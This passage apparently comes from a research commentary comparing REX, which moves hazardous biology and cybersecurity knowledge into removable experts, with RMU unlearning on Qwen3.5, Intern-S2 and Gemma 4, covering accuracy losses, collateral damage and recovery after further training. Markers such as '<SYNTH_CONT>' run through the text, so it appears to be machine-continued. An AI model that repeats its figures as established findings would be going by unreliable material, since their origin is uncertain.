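| Gemma 4 | REX | 33.6 | 68.7 | 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that removing the new experts changes Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than three points. The baseline for that figure is the model after relocation, which had already lowered the score. Compared with the original models, the loss is 5.2 points in Qwen3.5, 4.0 in Intern-S2 and 5.6 in Gemma 4.

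REX does not clearly cause less collateral damage than RMU either. A separately tuned RMU run on Gemma 4 reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 29.2% and kept MMLU accuracy at 70.0%. Both results are better than REX's, but the RMU model scored lower than REX on a test of everyday reasoning.

REX's advantage is that the removal lasts longer, partly because the developer puts the new experts back in during further training and takes them out again at the end. Without that step, the scores rose to between 55.7% and 64.6%, which suggests that a good deal of the hazardous knowledge, or of what a model needs to rebuild it, remained outside the deleted experts.

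When the target was cybersecurity, Gemma 4's score on arithmetic word problems unexpectedly fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Putting the new experts back restored 9.5 points, as much as it restored on hazardous cybersecurity. After further training, the model without the experts scored 69.9% on arithmetic, so most of the loss was probably a disruption that the model could adjust to. The loss resembles the temporary damage that Cloud and colleagues saw when they deleted their virology units.

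Most of the MMLU loss from removing biology is in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but account for 57% to 75% of the decline. In Intern-S2, RMU alone left accuracy on these subjects at 85.8%, while REX reduced it to 68.2%. On all other subjects, the two versions scored 84.2% and 83.2%.

The two versions had similar scores on hazardous biology before further training, so REX's extra damage to neighbouring subjects was not necessary to stop the model from answering those questions. But further training almost eliminated RMU's forgetting, although much of REX's remained. Perhaps lasting removal damages more adjacent knowledge because the model stores that knowledge together with the hazardous knowledge. Alternatively, REX may have moved ordinary biology along with the target because its biology training text, the WMDP collection of research papers,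 contains a lot of both. Repeating the relocation with ordinary biology papers among the general text would help distinguish these explanations.
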